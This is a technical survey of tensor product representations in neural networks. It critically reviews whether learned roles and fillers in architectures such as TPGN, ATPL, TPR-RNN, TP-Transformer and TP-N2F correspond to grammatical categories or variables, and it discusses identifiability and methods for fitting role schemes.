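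The obvious control would be to run the same algorithm on the LSTM baseline, but Huang and colleagues do not report doing so. A second test would be to predict the exact word from u_t when its part of speech is already known. If the predictions were accurate, the roles would contain information about the word's identity beyond its part of speech. One could also replace each u_t with the centre of its cluster and measure how much the captions change. Small changes would suggest that the cluster is the role, while large changes would suggest that differences within a cluster matter.

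### Attentive Tensor Product Learning

A follow-up, *Attentive Tensor Product Learning* (Huang, Deng and colleagues, 2018), tried to use the unbinding vectors. Its network, ATPL, keeps a literal TPR of the words it has generated so far. ATPL computes each new role vector as u_t = U a_t, where U is a fixed matrix with perpendicular columns of length one and a_t is a list of weights between 0 and 1. It uses the same vector for binding and unbinding.

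Using one vector for both requires the roles to be perpendicular, and these can't quite be. Because the columns of U are perpendicular, the product of two role vectors reduces to the product of their weights:

```
u_s · u_t = a_s · a_t = Σ a_s,i a_t,i
```

The weights come from a sigmoid, so they are always above zero, and so is the sum. The sum can be tiny if the two roles put their weight on different columns, but nothing in the published training objective encourages this. Some of the intrusion Smolensky described is therefore unavoidable in the network's TPR.

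The evidence that these vectors contain grammar comes from tagging and parsing. The network first learned to copy sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*, without grammatical labels. A second network used its unbinding vectors to predict parts of speech and reached 97.4% on a standard test section, against 97.3% for the Stanford tagger. Huang and colleagues take this to confirm that the vectors capture grammatical information. But the second network also receives the word itself, which is enough for about 90% accuracy on newspaper text, and its bidirectional LSTM can use the neighbouring words' vectors to make up the rest. The unbinding vectors' contribution can't be determined without a run that leaves them out or replaces them with the states of an ordinary LSTM.

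The parser is weaker, with an F1 score (which combines precision and coverage) of 0.908 against 0.921 for an earlier neural parser. ATPL scores 0.965 if it is given the correct phrase boundaries and only has to name the phrases, but the earlier parser was not given those boundaries.

Huang and colleagues also say that ATPL separates grammar from vocabulary, so that unbinding vectors could characterise an author's grammatical style and fillers the author's choice of words. They do not test this claim about telltale roles. The copying task gives some reason to doubt it, because u_t helps to reproduce a particular word, and keeping that word's identity out of u_t does not improve the network's performance.

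### Syntax in the fillers

Jiang and colleagues trained their summarisation network on 227,000 BBC articles with one-sentence summaries, froze it, and then trained probes on its roles, its fillers and the final vectors that combine them. The probes predicted properties of the word the network was about to generate. Three of the tasks concern syntax or sentence structure: part of speech, the grammatical relation between two words, and semantic role (who did what to whom). The fourth, named-entity type (such as person or place), depends more on meaning. The F1 scores at the last of the six layers were as follows.

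| Task | Roles | Fillers | Combined | Ordinary transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 56.0 | 73.9 | 74.5 | 73.3 |
| Grammatical relation | 60.8 | 86.8 | 86.6 | 86.1 |
| Semantic role | 71.8 | 79.2 | 78.2 | 78.1 |
| Named entity type | 42.2 | 76.1 | 73.8 | 73.3 |

The fillers outperform the roles on every task, including the syntactic ones, at every layer. So syntactic information is not confined to the roles. It could not be in this design, because the network computes the role weights from the filler vector, and a role can therefore only contain information that the filler already had.

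Jiang and colleagues argue more modestly for a division of labour between roles and fillers. They note that the roles do worst on named entities, where they trail the fillers by 34 points, compared with 18 points on parts of speech. They also observe that the fillers predict parts of speech less well than the ordinary transformer's vectors do, as one would expect if the roles carried some of that information instead. This is true only in the first three layers, by between 1 and 2 points. In the last three, the fillers are slightly ahead.

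The comparison between tasks needs a baseline the paper lacks. The tasks have different sets of labels, and a probe that always gave the most common answer would score much higher on some than on others. Semantic roles may be one of the tasks where it would score high, since the role vectors' score on them stays between 71.8 and 73.8 through all six layers, while their score on parts of speech climbs from 36.1 to 56.0. Hewitt and Liang's random labels would have helped here too. Small differences between the two networks also mean little, because the authors tested each probe on summaries its own network had written.

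The network rarely blends dictionary entries, since one entry has a weight above 0.98 in more than 90% of selections. But each word gets eight selections, one for each of the layer's attention heads, from a dictionary of 50 entries. That allows 50⁸ combinations, or about 39 trillion, more than enough to give every word in any language its own role. Near-discrete selection therefore doesn't prevent roles from revealing word identity, and the probes did not test how well a role vector identifies the exact word.

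The network wrote better summaries than an ordinary transformer, scoring 35.8 against 34.5 on ROUGE-1, which measures word overlap with the reference summary. A version with continuous roles and no dictionary scored 32.0. Jiang and colleagues attribute the improvement to the separation of syntax from meaning. But the fillers still contain a lot of syntax, so it seems more likely that a discrete dictionary helps for some other reason, or that a partial separation is enough.

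### Repairing the separation

By 2024 some researchers were treating poor separation of roles and fillers as a fault to fix. In *Attention-based Iterative Decomposition for Tensor Product Representation*, Park, Choi and Lee (2024) argue that TPR networks split their input into roles and fillers with simple layers that fail on unfamiliar combinations. They replace these layers with AID, which makes the roles and fillers compete for parts of the input over several rounds.

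They tested it on a memory task with pairs of words (x, y). The network reads a list of pairs and then has to recall y when given x, so x should act as the role and y as the filler. During testing, the pairs combine words that never occurred together in training. To measure separation, Park and colleagues use three scores known as DCI:

- Disentanglement is high if each vector carries information about only one of x and y. A shared role would lower it.
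- Completeness is high if the information about x, or about y, sits in a single vector. A split category would lower it.
- Informativeness is the accuracy with which one can predict x and y from the vectors.

In one training condition, AID raised disentanglement from 0.92 to 0.97 in a network called Fast Weight Memory. Completeness with AID was only about 0.67, but the network has two role vectors and one filler vector for each pair, so the category, x, is split between the two roles. If x were split equally and y were entirely in the filler, the standard formula would give about 0.68.

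The baseline scored 0.92 on DCI, but when Park and colleagues compared the directions of its role vectors, they found that different x words had overlapping roles. With AID, the roles were close to perpendicular. DCI misses this overlap because a role can carry information about x alone and still overlap with the role for another x. Unbinding then returns a mixture of fillers, even though the network has separated roles from fillers.

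AID also improved question answering. Adding it to Fast Weight Memory cut the error rate from 2.85% to 1.21% on test stories with names that had not appeared in the same kind of story during training. A larger version of the original network, with more parameters than the AID version, had an error rate of 2.16%.

A second module, D3, again gives the roles dictionaries of learned entries, and the network blends the few closest matches (Park, Kim and Lee, 2024, *Discrete Dictionary-based Decomposition Layer for Structured Representation Learning*). D3 raised accuracy on the hardest version of the memory task from 44.9% to 99.3%, but most of that gain did not come from the dictionary, because the same module without one reached 89.0%. With larger entries, accuracy was 91.7% without a dictionary and 94.3% with one. The only evidence that D3 separates roles better is a set of heatmaps in which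 roles for different words look closer to perpendicular.

The dictionary entries that D3 selects describe only part of a role, which also makes D3 harder to interpret. The module adds a second vector, computed directly from the input, to the blend of entries, and performance drops sharply without it. Park and colleagues say that interpretations of a TPR network are reliable only when its roles are independent and its unbinding vectors match them, as the theory requires. These conditions are needed because they make the fillers recoverable, but they don't make a role correspond to anything a person would recognise.

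### Soft TPR and the value of supervision

The largest measured improvement comes from work on images. *Fully Distributed, Flexible Compositional Visual Representations via Soft Tensor Products* (Sun, Pagnucco and Song, 2024) treats properties such as floor colour as roles and values such as magenta as fillers. Its network produces a vector that only has to be close to a true TPR. A decoder then unbinds each role, replaces the result with the nearest entry in a filler dictionary, and rebuilds an exact TPR from these entries.

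The table gives the DCI scores of the rebuilt TPRs on three sets of images, next to the best competing method for each set.

| Images | Soft TPR | Best competitor |
|---|---|---|
| Cars3D | 0.863 | 0.664 |
| MPI3D | 0.828 | 0.475 |
| Shapes3D | 0.926 | 0.963 |

Soft TPR's 74% gain on MPI3D is over a competitor trained without supervision. The best score among methods that, like Soft TPR, learned from paired images was 0.355. Soft TPR came second on Shapes3D.

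Soft TPR's role vectors are random and fixed during training. The network learns from pairs of images that differ in one property, and the training signal identifies that property. This gives the network information about what each role is for, which TPRN and TPGN lacked. Soft TPR is therefore good evidence that a network can keep roles separate when someone specifies them, but weak evidence that it would find them by itself.

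When Sun and colleagues forced the network's output to match an exact TPR, the MPI3D score fell from 0.828 to 0.598. They suggest that exact TPRs are too small a target for training to hit reliably. With 100 labelled examples from Cars3D, a second network also predicted the properties better from the loose vectors than from the rebuilt TPRs, with an R² (the share of variation explained) of 0.638 compared with 0.361. An analyst can read only the rebuilt TPRs. The loose vectors, which deviate from them, may simply be easier to learn from, but they may also carry information that no role-filler pair describes.

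### Work from 2026

Recent work has moved in two directions. One is to look for separate roles and fillers in networks that have no binding operation. This is in line with what Zhang and McCoy call the Tensor Product Representation hypothesis, that neural representations in general have this structure. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) applies the hypothesis to OthelloGPT, a transformer trained on the board game Othello. The probe uses a vector for each of the 64 squares as the roles and a vector for each colour as the fillers, and it can reconstruct the board from the network's internal state. The analysts chose the squares as roles in advance, so the result doesn't show that the squares would have emerged as roles without that choice. It does show that a network can keep position and content fairly separate without an architecture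 designed to do so, which makes the missing LSTM control for TPGN more important.

The other approach is to train a network to produce role-filler structure. *Disentanglement with Holographic Reduced Representations* (2026) describes a network that learns to output sums of role-filler pairs, such as "breed: Chihuahua" and "size: small" for a picture of a dog. The network uses a more compact binding operation than the outer product, and the paper presents it as a proof of concept.

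Better separation may also help less than its advocates hope. Civelekoǧlu and Prémont-Schwarz, in *TPR-Attention for Combinatorial Generalization*, cite evidence that a network with well-separated factors can still fail to recombine them, for example by handling red circles and blue squares but not red squares. They propose building TPRs into the attention mechanism so that the network uses the separated factors when it computes its answer.

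## Roles as symbolic variables in reasoning and mathematics

Some designers of explicit-binding networks applied them to mathematics and simple stories, and the roles they reported look more like the variables of algebra or a computer program than like parts of speech. These tasks provide a stricter standard than grammar for judging roles. A network could divide English into categories that differ from a textbook's and still handle the language well, but a digit is either in the denominator or not, and a question about a story such as "Where is Mary?" has one right answer.

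### What makes a role a variable

A variable lets one rule cover many cases. *A Short Survey of Systematic Generalization* (2022) gives the example "X barks if X is a dog", which replaces separate rules for each dog. *Towards an integration of deep learning and neuroscience* (2016) includes a definition of variable binding by the psychologist Gary Marcus and colleagues, who describe it as tying a variable, such as X or "subject", to an arbitrary instance of it, such as a number or a word.

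A role that is a variable must do the same job for arbitrary values, including values that never filled it in training. The network must be able to replace the value, as a program does when x = 5 follows x = 3. It must also read every value with the same operation, rather than use a separate procedure for each. Ordinary computers do this with addressable memory, as Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025) explain in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?* The variable is an address, and the program fetches whatever is stored there.

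A role that only correlates with position can look very similar to one that tracks function. Wu and colleagues trained an ordinary transformer on 17-line programs with lines such as "k = 2" and "j = k", and asked it for the value of one variable. For a long stretch of training, it got 56% of the answers right, largely by giving the number on the first or second line. It scored over 90% on programs whose answer was on the first line, so anyone who tested it only on those would have thought it could follow variables. It later learned to do so and got over 99.9% of the answers right, but it kept using the first-line shortcut on programs where that worked. A good test therefore needs cases in which position and function give different answers.

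Particular words can mislead in the same way. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (Li and Webb, 2026), networks complete patterns of the form ABA or ABB after seeing one example. In one condition, every token appeared only as A or only as B during training. The networks did almost perfectly on new problems that kept the tokens in these roles. But when Li and Webb reversed the roles, networks with a small vocabulary failed because they had learned which tokens were As and which were Bs, not the pattern.

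A model can also build a variable from position. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) proposes that some parts of a language model pass on where a token sits in an example but not which token it is. If the third token matches the first, the pattern is ABA, whatever the tokens are.

### A memory that can be overwritten

*Learning to Reason with Third-Order Tensor Products* (Schlag and Schmidhuber, 2018) introduced TPR-RNN, a network built for bAbI, a set of 20 artificial question-answering tasks. In a typical story, Mary goes to the kitchen, Daniel picks up the milk, and the question is where Mary is.

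For each sentence, small subnetworks compute two entity vectors and three relation vectors. A basic memory entry joins a source entity, a relation and a target entity, so "Mary went to the kitchen" could become Mary ⊗ is-at ⊗ kitchen. The symbol ⊗ stands for the outer product, and using it twice gives a three-dimensional block of numbers instead of a table. The memory F is the sum of all the entries. To read it, the network takes an entity e and a relation r and computes

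```
w_k = Σᵢ Σⱼ F_ijk eᵢ rⱼ
```

which returns the target stored under that pair. The entity and the relation together act as the role, and the target is the filler. Before storing a new target, the network reads the old one, w, and subtracts it:

```
F  ←  F  −  e ⊗ r ⊗ w  +  e ⊗ r ⊗ (new target)
```

If Mary then goes to the garden, this step removes the kitchen from memory and stores the garden in its place. The architecture therefore supports reassignment, unlike TPRN. The replacement is exact only if |e|²|r|² equals 1, because reading multiplies the stored target by this product. If the product is 0.8, the network subtracts 80% of the kitchen and leaves the other 20% in memory with the garden. The architecture doesn't fix the lengths of e and r, so training has to bring the product close to 1.

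The network has two further operations. "Move" stores the old target under a second relation, which could serve as "was at", and "backlink" stores the pair in reverse, from target to source. When Schlag and Schmidhuber removed both, the network still solved 12 of the 20 tasks with an error of at most 5%. With only the backlink restored, it solved 19. They found this surprising, because the obvious symbolic solutions to some of these tasks need more steps than writing alone allows. The network had evidently found other solutions, so an operation's intended purpose does not reliably indicate how the network uses it.

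### What the similarity plots show

To find out what the vectors stood for, Schlag and Schmidhuber grouped all the distinct sentences from one task's validation stories by the similarity of their vectors. The first entity vector gave four groups, one for each entity in the stories. Vectors from different groups were almost perpendicular, which keeps intrusion low. The first relation vector gave three looser groups, for going somewhere, picking something up and putting something down.

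The second entity vector separated the locations less cleanly, grouping the kitchen with the bathroom and the garden with the hallway. The network's average error on this task was below 2%, so it must distinguish the kitchen from the bathroom, perhaps through small differences within the group or through another vector. An analyst who labelled only the groups would miss this distinction.

In a larger network trained on all 20 tasks, the two entity vectors seem to have swapped functions. The first now groups sentences by place or object, putting "mary travelled to the kitchen" with "jason went to the kitchen", while the second mostly groups them by subject. The architecture allows this because the backlink also stores each pair in reverse. "Source" and "target" therefore name slots in the equations, and an analyst has to work out what each slot holds in every newly trained network.

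The published sentence lists also include a more demanding case, in which the second entity vector groups "the hallway is west of the office" with other sentences about where the hallway is, and "the office is west of the hallway" with sentences about where the office is. Both sentences contain the same two places, so the vector does more than detect a word. But the place being located always comes first in these sentences, and the network first multiplies each word's vector by a position vector, so the entity vector could stand for "the place named first". A sentence such as "west of the office is the hallway" would distinguish between the two explanations.

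### New names in old roles

Schlag and Schmidhuber tested more directly whether the roles work for arbitrary values. They added five new names to eight of the tasks but left 19 of the 40 name-task combinations out of training. One name appeared in training stories for all eight tasks, and another appeared in stories for only one. The network remained highly accurate on the combinations it had not seen, which suggests that it had learned much of each task independently of the names.

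Results were less favourable in a later test on the bAbI stories that Park and colleagues used to evaluate their module AID. TPR-RNN's error rose from 0.79% with familiar names to 8.74% with names new to the task. The error of Transformer-XL, which has no explicit binding operation, rose from 3.71% to 8.72%, so the clear advantage of explicit binding with familiar names disappeared with new ones. TPR-RNN still answered more than 91% of the questions correctly, so its roles function largely as variables, but they depend on the value more than a variable should.

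The training data may be partly responsible, since many bAbI tasks use the same four names. Li and Webb replaced a network's internal vector for A with the one for B, or the reverse, and measured how often its answer changed to fit the other pattern. With a vocabulary of 100 tokens, the answer changed in 5% of trials with two rules and 95% with ten. They found that data had similar effects in multilayer perceptrons, which lack the transformer's attention mechanism, and concluded that diverse data matters more than architecture. If that holds for TPR-RNN, more varied stories might improve its roles more than a better binding operation would.

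### Numerators and denominators

The TP-Transformer was applied to a much harder set of problems, the Mathematics Dataset, whose 56 modules cover topics from arithmetic to calculus. The network receives each problem as a string of characters and must produce the exact answer.

A transformer keeps a vector for every character and updates it through attention heads, each of which fetches a weighted average of information from other characters. In the TP-Transformer, each head also computes a role vector from the current state z of the character that is doing the fetching:

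```
r = Wz + b
```

The head multiplies the fetched information by r, entry by entry. Schlag and colleagues interpret r as the relation between the two characters.

Schlag and colleagues motivate roles with the strings (a/b)/(c/d) and (a/d)/(c/b). Suppose that attention retrieves b for a and d for c, and that the next layer adds the results for a and c. Without roles, the sum contains a, b, c and d but doesn't record how they were paired. With roles, it contains r_a⊙b + r_c⊙d, where ⊙ is entry-by-entry multiplication. Exchanging b and d changes this sum by (r_a − r_c)⊙(d − b), which is generally not zero. The argument assumes a transformer with one head per layer and no other processing between layers. They acknowledge that a standard transformer could avoid the ambiguity by using other heads or its nonlinear layers.

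To see what the roles represented, they ran 128 arithmetic problems through the model and took the role vectors from one randomly chosen head in the encoder's final layer. They grouped these vectors into 20 clusters with k-means and inspected the clusters by hand. Some clusters corresponded to digits in a numerator and others to digits in a denominator. For instance, cluster 9 covered the ones digit of a number in the numerator, and cluster 6 covered the ones digit of a number in the denominator.

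The most interesting examples are fractions divided by fractions. Because (a/b)/(c/d) equals (a·d)/(b·c), d belongs in the numerator of the simplified fraction, although it is written as a denominator. The network's clusters group d with numerators. A role that meant "comes after a slash" would group it with denominators, so these examples are good evidence that the roles follow the mathematics at least some of the time.

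Schlag and colleagues show a few correctly solved problems but do not count how many digits fall into the expected cluster. They examined one of the encoder's 48 heads. Since r is a linear function of z, the clusters might also be present in z, and an ordinary transformer might have them too. Schlag and colleagues trained an ordinary transformer for comparison but did not run the same clustering on it.

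These roles also differ from variables in what they bind. In 3/7, a variable called "denominator" would have the value 7. But Schlag and colleagues' attention maps show that the head retrieves the division sign for digits in the denominator, so it binds the relation "second argument of" to "/" and not to 7. The role vector is closer to a label on the digit than to a variable in the programmer's sense, because the network has no fixed "denominator" vector that it can use to look up the number stored there. Such a label could still help an analyst a good deal.

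If the roles worked for any value, they should help with problems beyond the training range, such as those with larger numbers or more terms. Schlag and colleagues report the accuracy of three sizes of TP-Transformer on these "extrapolation" problems and on problems similar to the training set.

| Network | Weights | Similar problems | Extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 44.2 million | 79.54% | 53.28% |
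| TP-Transformer | 49.1 million | 81.92% | 54.67% |
| TP-Transformer B | 43.0 million | 80.52% | 52.04% |
| TP-Transformer C | 30.0 million | 79.02% | 54.71% |

The full-size network, which has 11% more weights than the ordinary transformer, does better on both tests. Version B, which is close to the ordinary transformer in size, scores a point higher on similar problems and a point lower on extrapolation. The smallest version does well on extrapolation for its size, but there is no consistent advantage of the kind general-purpose variables should give.

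### Comparing explicit roles with an ordinary transformer

*Compositional Processing Emerges in Neural Networks Solving Math Problems*, by Russin, Fernandez and colleagues (2021), compares the TP-Transformer with the ordinary transformer. They asked whether the networks evaluate an expression such as (x₁ + x₂)/x₃ in parts, computing the sum before the division. They wrote about 200 problems with single-digit numbers for each of six types of expression and gave them to trained copies of both networks.

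If the vector at the plus sign represents the sum, two problems whose sums are 8 and 9 should have more similar vectors there than two problems whose sums are 8 and 15. Russin and colleagues therefore measured the rank correlation between the distance between two vectors and the difference between their partial results. A correlation of 1 would mean that ranking pairs of problems by vector distance gives the same order as ranking them by difference in partial results.

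Overall, the ordinary transformer represented partial results about as well as the TP-Transformer, without explicit roles. Over all expressions, the correlation was 0.314 for the ordinary transformer and 0.310 for the TP-Transformer, and each network had the higher correlation on nine of the 18 operators in the six expressions. The TP-Transformer had the higher correlation on five of the six divisions, which fits the numerator and denominator clusters, but by no more than 0.074. It was also slightly more selective. When Russin and colleagues compared the vectors at one operator with the result of a different operator in the same problem, its correlation dropped to 0.122 and the ordinary transformer's to 0.167.

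This comparison can't isolate the effect of explicit roles, because the TP-Transformer had trained for 1.7 million steps and the ordinary transformer for 700,000. Their accuracy on mixed arithmetic was about 83% and 61%, respectively. With equal training, the ordinary transformer's correlations might have been higher or lower. Still, the TP-Transformer's partial results were no clearer overall, despite its extra training, additional weights and better accuracy.

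The correlations also do not show whether a network uses the information. On problems of the form x₁ + x₂·x₃, the ordinary transformer was right 38% of the time and the TP-Transformer 92%. Yet the ordinary transformer's vectors at the multiplication sign correlated more strongly with the product (0.251 against 0.132). Russin and colleagues did not edit the vectors to see whether the answer changed, a test that Soulos and colleagues ran on a network trained on SCAN, a set of artificial navigation commands.

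The roles may also change with the values they are bound to. Russin and colleagues analysed several kinds of vector from each head, including the TP-Transformer's role vectors, but because the results were qualitatively similar, they reported only those for the queries, the vectors that determine what a head attends to. If the role vectors at a plus sign also track the size of the sum, they differ from a variable's address, which should be the same whether the sum is 8 or 15. Separate results for the role vectors would show how serious this problem is.

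### TP-N2F and variables supplied by the output format

TP-N2F, which Chen, Huang and colleagues (2020) describe in *Mapping Natural-language Problems to Formal-language Solutions Using Structured Neural Representations*, turns a word problem into a short program. One problem says that subtracting 20 from 60 percent of a number gives 88, and asks for the number. The network produces:

```
(add, n0, n2)  (divide, n1, const100)  (divide, #0, #1)
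```

Here n0, n1 and n2 are the numbers in the order they appear in the question, and #0 and #1 are the results of the first and second steps. The program computes 20 + 88 = 108, then 60/100 = 0.6, and finally 108/0.6 = 180.

To produce each step, the decoder (the half of the network that writes the program) treats its internal state H as

```
H = a₁ ⊗ r ⊗ p₁  +  a₂ ⊗ r ⊗ p₂
```

where r is the operation, a₁ and a₂ are its arguments, and p₁ and p₂ are the positions "first argument" and "second argument". The decoder unbinds a position first and then the operation. Its two unbinding vectors for position are the same for every step of every program, so it reads the first argument in the same way whether that argument is n0 or const100. It therefore meets the condition on reading more clearly than the TP-Transformer does.

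The designers supplied the meaning of the positions. During training, the objective compares the network's first argument with the correct first argument and penalises any mismatch. The vector p₁ stands for "first argument" because the output format reserves that place for it, so an analyst does not need to inspect p₁ to discover its meaning. The designers also supplied the variables in the programs. #0 is a real variable, but the network only has to name it in the right place, and a separate script runs the program and gives it the value 108.

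Chen and colleagues prove that H must be a TPR if the decoder produces the correct output. They extend the unbinding vectors to a full basis and write H in terms of the corresponding role vectors. Because unbinding returns the correct fillers, those fillers must be the coefficients of the roles, and anything left over in H has no effect on unbinding. The proof is sound, but it would apply to any matrix from which the decoder produced the right answers. It describes how the decoder reads H but provides little information about how the rest of the network builds it.

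The encoder, which reads the question, is more like TPRN. It has a dictionary of 50 roles. Chen and colleagues looked at selected questions and concluded that role 12 marks what a question asks for and role 3 marks the information it provides. They do not report precision or coverage for either role. In one question, the word "a" occurs twice with different meanings, and the encoder gives both occurrences the same role but different fillers.

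The decoder's supplied structure also seems to help more on its own than the encoder's roles do. On AlgoLisp, a set of programming problems described in words, an ordinary network solved 76.83% of the cleaned test set. Adding only the role-filler encoder raised accuracy to 77.67%, while adding only the structured decoder raised it to 84.44%. Adding both raised it to 93.48%, so the encoder's roles were useful when combined with the decoder, even though their meaning is uncertain.

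### Formulas and sentences

Claims about roles are easier to test when the task has a known symbolic solution. For bAbI, Smolensky, Lee and colleagues (2016) had already worked out by hand how to perform the necessary inferences with TPRs in *Basic Reasoning with Tensor Product Representations*. For fractions, a short program could label every digit as part of the numerator or the denominator and count how often the network's clusters match those labels. Schlag and colleagues could have run this count on thousands of problems, so its absence is a gap in the analysis rather than a limit of the method.

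Wu and colleagues ran such a test on an ordinary transformer, which has no built-in binding operation. They found one small set of dimensions that carried the numbers in a program and another that carried the variable names. When they replaced the contents of each set with those from a different program, the output changed as predicted in 92% of cases for numbers and 87% for names. This is stronger evidence for learned variables than anything published on the TP-Transformer's roles.

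Natural language has no such known solution to check the roles against. Two readers could disagree about which words in a question state "what it asks for", and therefore about whether role 12 marks them. But when a solution is known, analysts may look for the textbook method and stop when they find signs of it. TPR-RNN solved 12 tasks with writing alone, so a network may well have learned a different method.

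Controlled sentences can make language more like arithmetic in this respect. McCoy and colleagues fitted a TPR approximation to a network's encodings of sentences in which "scientist" appeared but was never the subject, and the approximation also worked for sentences in which it was. This tests the "arbitrary" part of Marcus's definition with ordinary words. Researchers could run a similar test on TPRN or TP-N2F by keeping a common noun out of subject position during training, then checking whether it takes the same role as other subjects.

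## Whether the role description is the only one that fits

A role can pass tests like these and still have more than one accurate description. In "The spy helped the poet", "spy" is the subject, but it is also the second word and the first noun. If a network gives "spy" and the matching words in similar sentences a role of their own, that role could stand for any of the three.

Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the data and the model's assumptions allow only one value for it. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) extends the term to explanations of neural networks, which are identifiable if no incompatible explanation meets the same standards. A role description is therefore identifiable if the same evidence would not support a different set of roles equally well.

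### Changes that the rest of the network can undo

In a single binding, multiplying the filler by a number and dividing the role by the same number changes nothing:

```
(c·f)(r/c)ᵀ = f·rᵀ
```

TPRN would produce the same encodings with filler vectors twice as long and role vectors half as long, so the length of a role vector means nothing by itself.

The whole role space can also change shape. Let A be any invertible matrix, and replace every role vector r with A·r. The encoding T then becomes

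```
Σ fᵢ(A·rᵢ)ᵀ = (Σ fᵢrᵢᵀ)Aᵀ = T·Aᵀ
```

If the next layer is linear, its weights can include the inverse of Aᵀ, and the output stays the same. The two tables for "Jay saw Kay" in the worked example at the start differ in exactly this way:

```
| 1 3 |   | 1 0 |   | 4 3 |
| 2 1 | × | 1 1 | = | 3 1 |
```

The subject and object roles are perpendicular in the first table and 45 degrees apart in the second, but a linear layer can compute the same outputs from either. The angles and distances between role vectors may therefore be partly accidental. This is a problem for interpreting the captioning network TPGN, because Huang and colleagues found its roles by clustering unbinding vectors with k-means, which groups vectors by distance. Replacing each unbinding vector u with A·u and changing the matrix S to compensate would leave every product S·u, and so every caption, the same, but k-means could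 return different clusters.

Some architectures allow fewer changes of role space. BiDAF's attention layer, which TPRN keeps, multiplies the encodings of question and passage words entry by entry, and most such changes would alter that product. The entry-by-entry binding in the TP-Transformer has a similar effect.

The names "role" and "filler" are partly a matter of choice, because nothing in TPRN's equations makes the smaller dictionary the grammatical one. TPRN computes both sets of weights with the same formula, and the two dictionaries differ only in size. Swapping them would turn the rows of each word's table into columns, which only reorders the numbers that the next layer receives.

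TPRN's word-by-word encoding is an advantage here, because a single outer product determines its two factors apart from scale. A sum of outer products does not:

```
J·r_subjᵀ + K·r_objᵀ  =  (J + K)·r_subjᵀ + K·(r_obj − r_subj)ᵀ
```

On the right-hand side, a mixture of Jay and Kay fills the subject role, and Kay fills a role that is the difference between object and subject. An analyst with only this sentence could not rule out this reading. With many sentences, it becomes hard to maintain because it needs a new mixture for every pair of names.

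### What a one-hot penalty settles

Because TPRN's 20 role vectors have only ten dimensions, at least ten independent changes to a word's role weights leave its role vector unchanged. To see how much this can affect a label in the two-dimensional example, let the subject role be (1, 0), the object role (0, 1) and the verb role (1, 1).

| | Subject weight | Object weight | Verb weight | Role vector |
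|---|---|---|---|---|
| First description | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 | (0.7, 0.7) |
| Second description | 0 | 0 | 0.7 | (0.7, 0.7) |

TPRN's sigmoid never gives exactly 0, but its output can get as close to 0 as training requires. After the rescaling that Palangi and colleagues use, the first description has weights of 0.71 each on subject and object, and the second has a weight of 1 on verb. With a threshold of 0.65, the word is both a subject and an object under the first description but only a verb under the second. The formula that chooses the next word's role gives the same result for both descriptions, because it uses the finished encoding of the previous word and not the weights.

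This freedom is smaller for a whole corpus than for one word, because TPRN has to compute the weights for every word with a single formula. The one-hot penalty reduces it further. If each word had a weight of 1 on one role and 0 on the others, and no two roles had the same vector, one could tell from the role vector which role the network had selected.

Even with the penalty, an analyst can renumber the roles, rescale them or change the role space, but these changes do not lower precision or coverage because every word keeps its weights. Duplicate roles are more troublesome. Two dictionary entries can have almost the same vector, so that one role appears under two numbers, and the penalty does not discourage this.

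It also does not always favour the simpler description when the weights are far from one-hot. In the table above, it is about 0.09 for the blend of subject and object but 0.30 for the verb alone, because it also pushes the sum of the squared weights towards 1. How close TPRN's weights came to one-hot is unclear. Palangi and colleagues call them approximately one-hot, but their threshold of 0.25 for the plural role suggests that many words had a blend of roles.

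### Fitting a stated role scheme

The freedoms discussed so far concern how to write down one network's roles. A larger question is whether those roles follow grammar, position or something else. *RNNs Implicitly Implement Tensor Product Representations* (McCoy, Linzen and colleagues, 2018) introduced a method for comparing such hypotheses, which McCoy and colleagues extended to large language models in 2026 under the name DISCOVER.

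The analyst first chooses a role scheme, a rule that assigns a role to every element of an input. DISCOVER then learns a vector for each filler and each role, together with a matrix W and a vector b, so that

```
W(Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b
```

comes as close as possible to the encodings of a trained network. Finally, the analyst gives these approximations to the network's own decoder, the part that produces the output, without training it any further. Substitution accuracy is the share of test inputs for which the decoder still gets the entire output right. The matrix W absorbs any invertible change of role space, much as a constant factor absorbs the difference between metres and feet.

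The main demonstration in 2026 used recurrent networks that reverse lists of up to six letters. All ten copies reversed every test list correctly. McCoy and colleagues compared five schemes:

| Scheme | Role of M in "Q M Z C" | Number of roles |
|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right | second | 6 |
| Right-to-left | third from last | 6 |
| Bidirectional | second and third from last | 21 |
| Neighbours | between Q and Z | 729 |
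| Bag-of-words | present | 1 |

Bidirectional roles gave a substitution accuracy of at least 99.98% in every copy. Right-to-left roles did nearly as well, as expected for reversal, and left-to-right roles did poorly. Bag-of-words roles, which record the letters but not their order, also failed. They serve as the null hypothesis that the network encodes no structure.

The neighbour scheme has 729 roles because each side of a letter can be any of 26 letters or the edge of the list. It did worse than the 21 bidirectional roles in every combination of task and architecture, including reversal, so the number of trainable values does not explain a good fit. A TPR also restricts how encodings can relate to each other. With left-to-right roles, for example, subtracting the encoding of QS from that of QMZ and adding the encoding of VS must give the encoding of VMZ. Many networks could reverse lists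 without obeying such equations.

The 2018 experiments used digits instead of letters and included a sixth scheme based on positions in a tree. The average substitution accuracies from these experiments show when the method can distinguish between schemes.

| Task | Left-to-right | Right-to-left | Bidirectional | Neighbours | Tree | Bag-of-words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the list | 0.87 | 0.11 | 0.99 | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.00 |
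| Reverse it | 0.06 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| Alternate between its two ends | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.99 | 0.63 | 0.36 | 0.00 |
| Sort it | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.89 |

Most of the schemes fail on copying, reversing and alternating, which depend on order, but all six fit about equally well on sorting, which does not depend on the original order. An analyst who tried only tree roles on the sorting network would have seen a score of 0.89 and might have concluded that the network represents trees.

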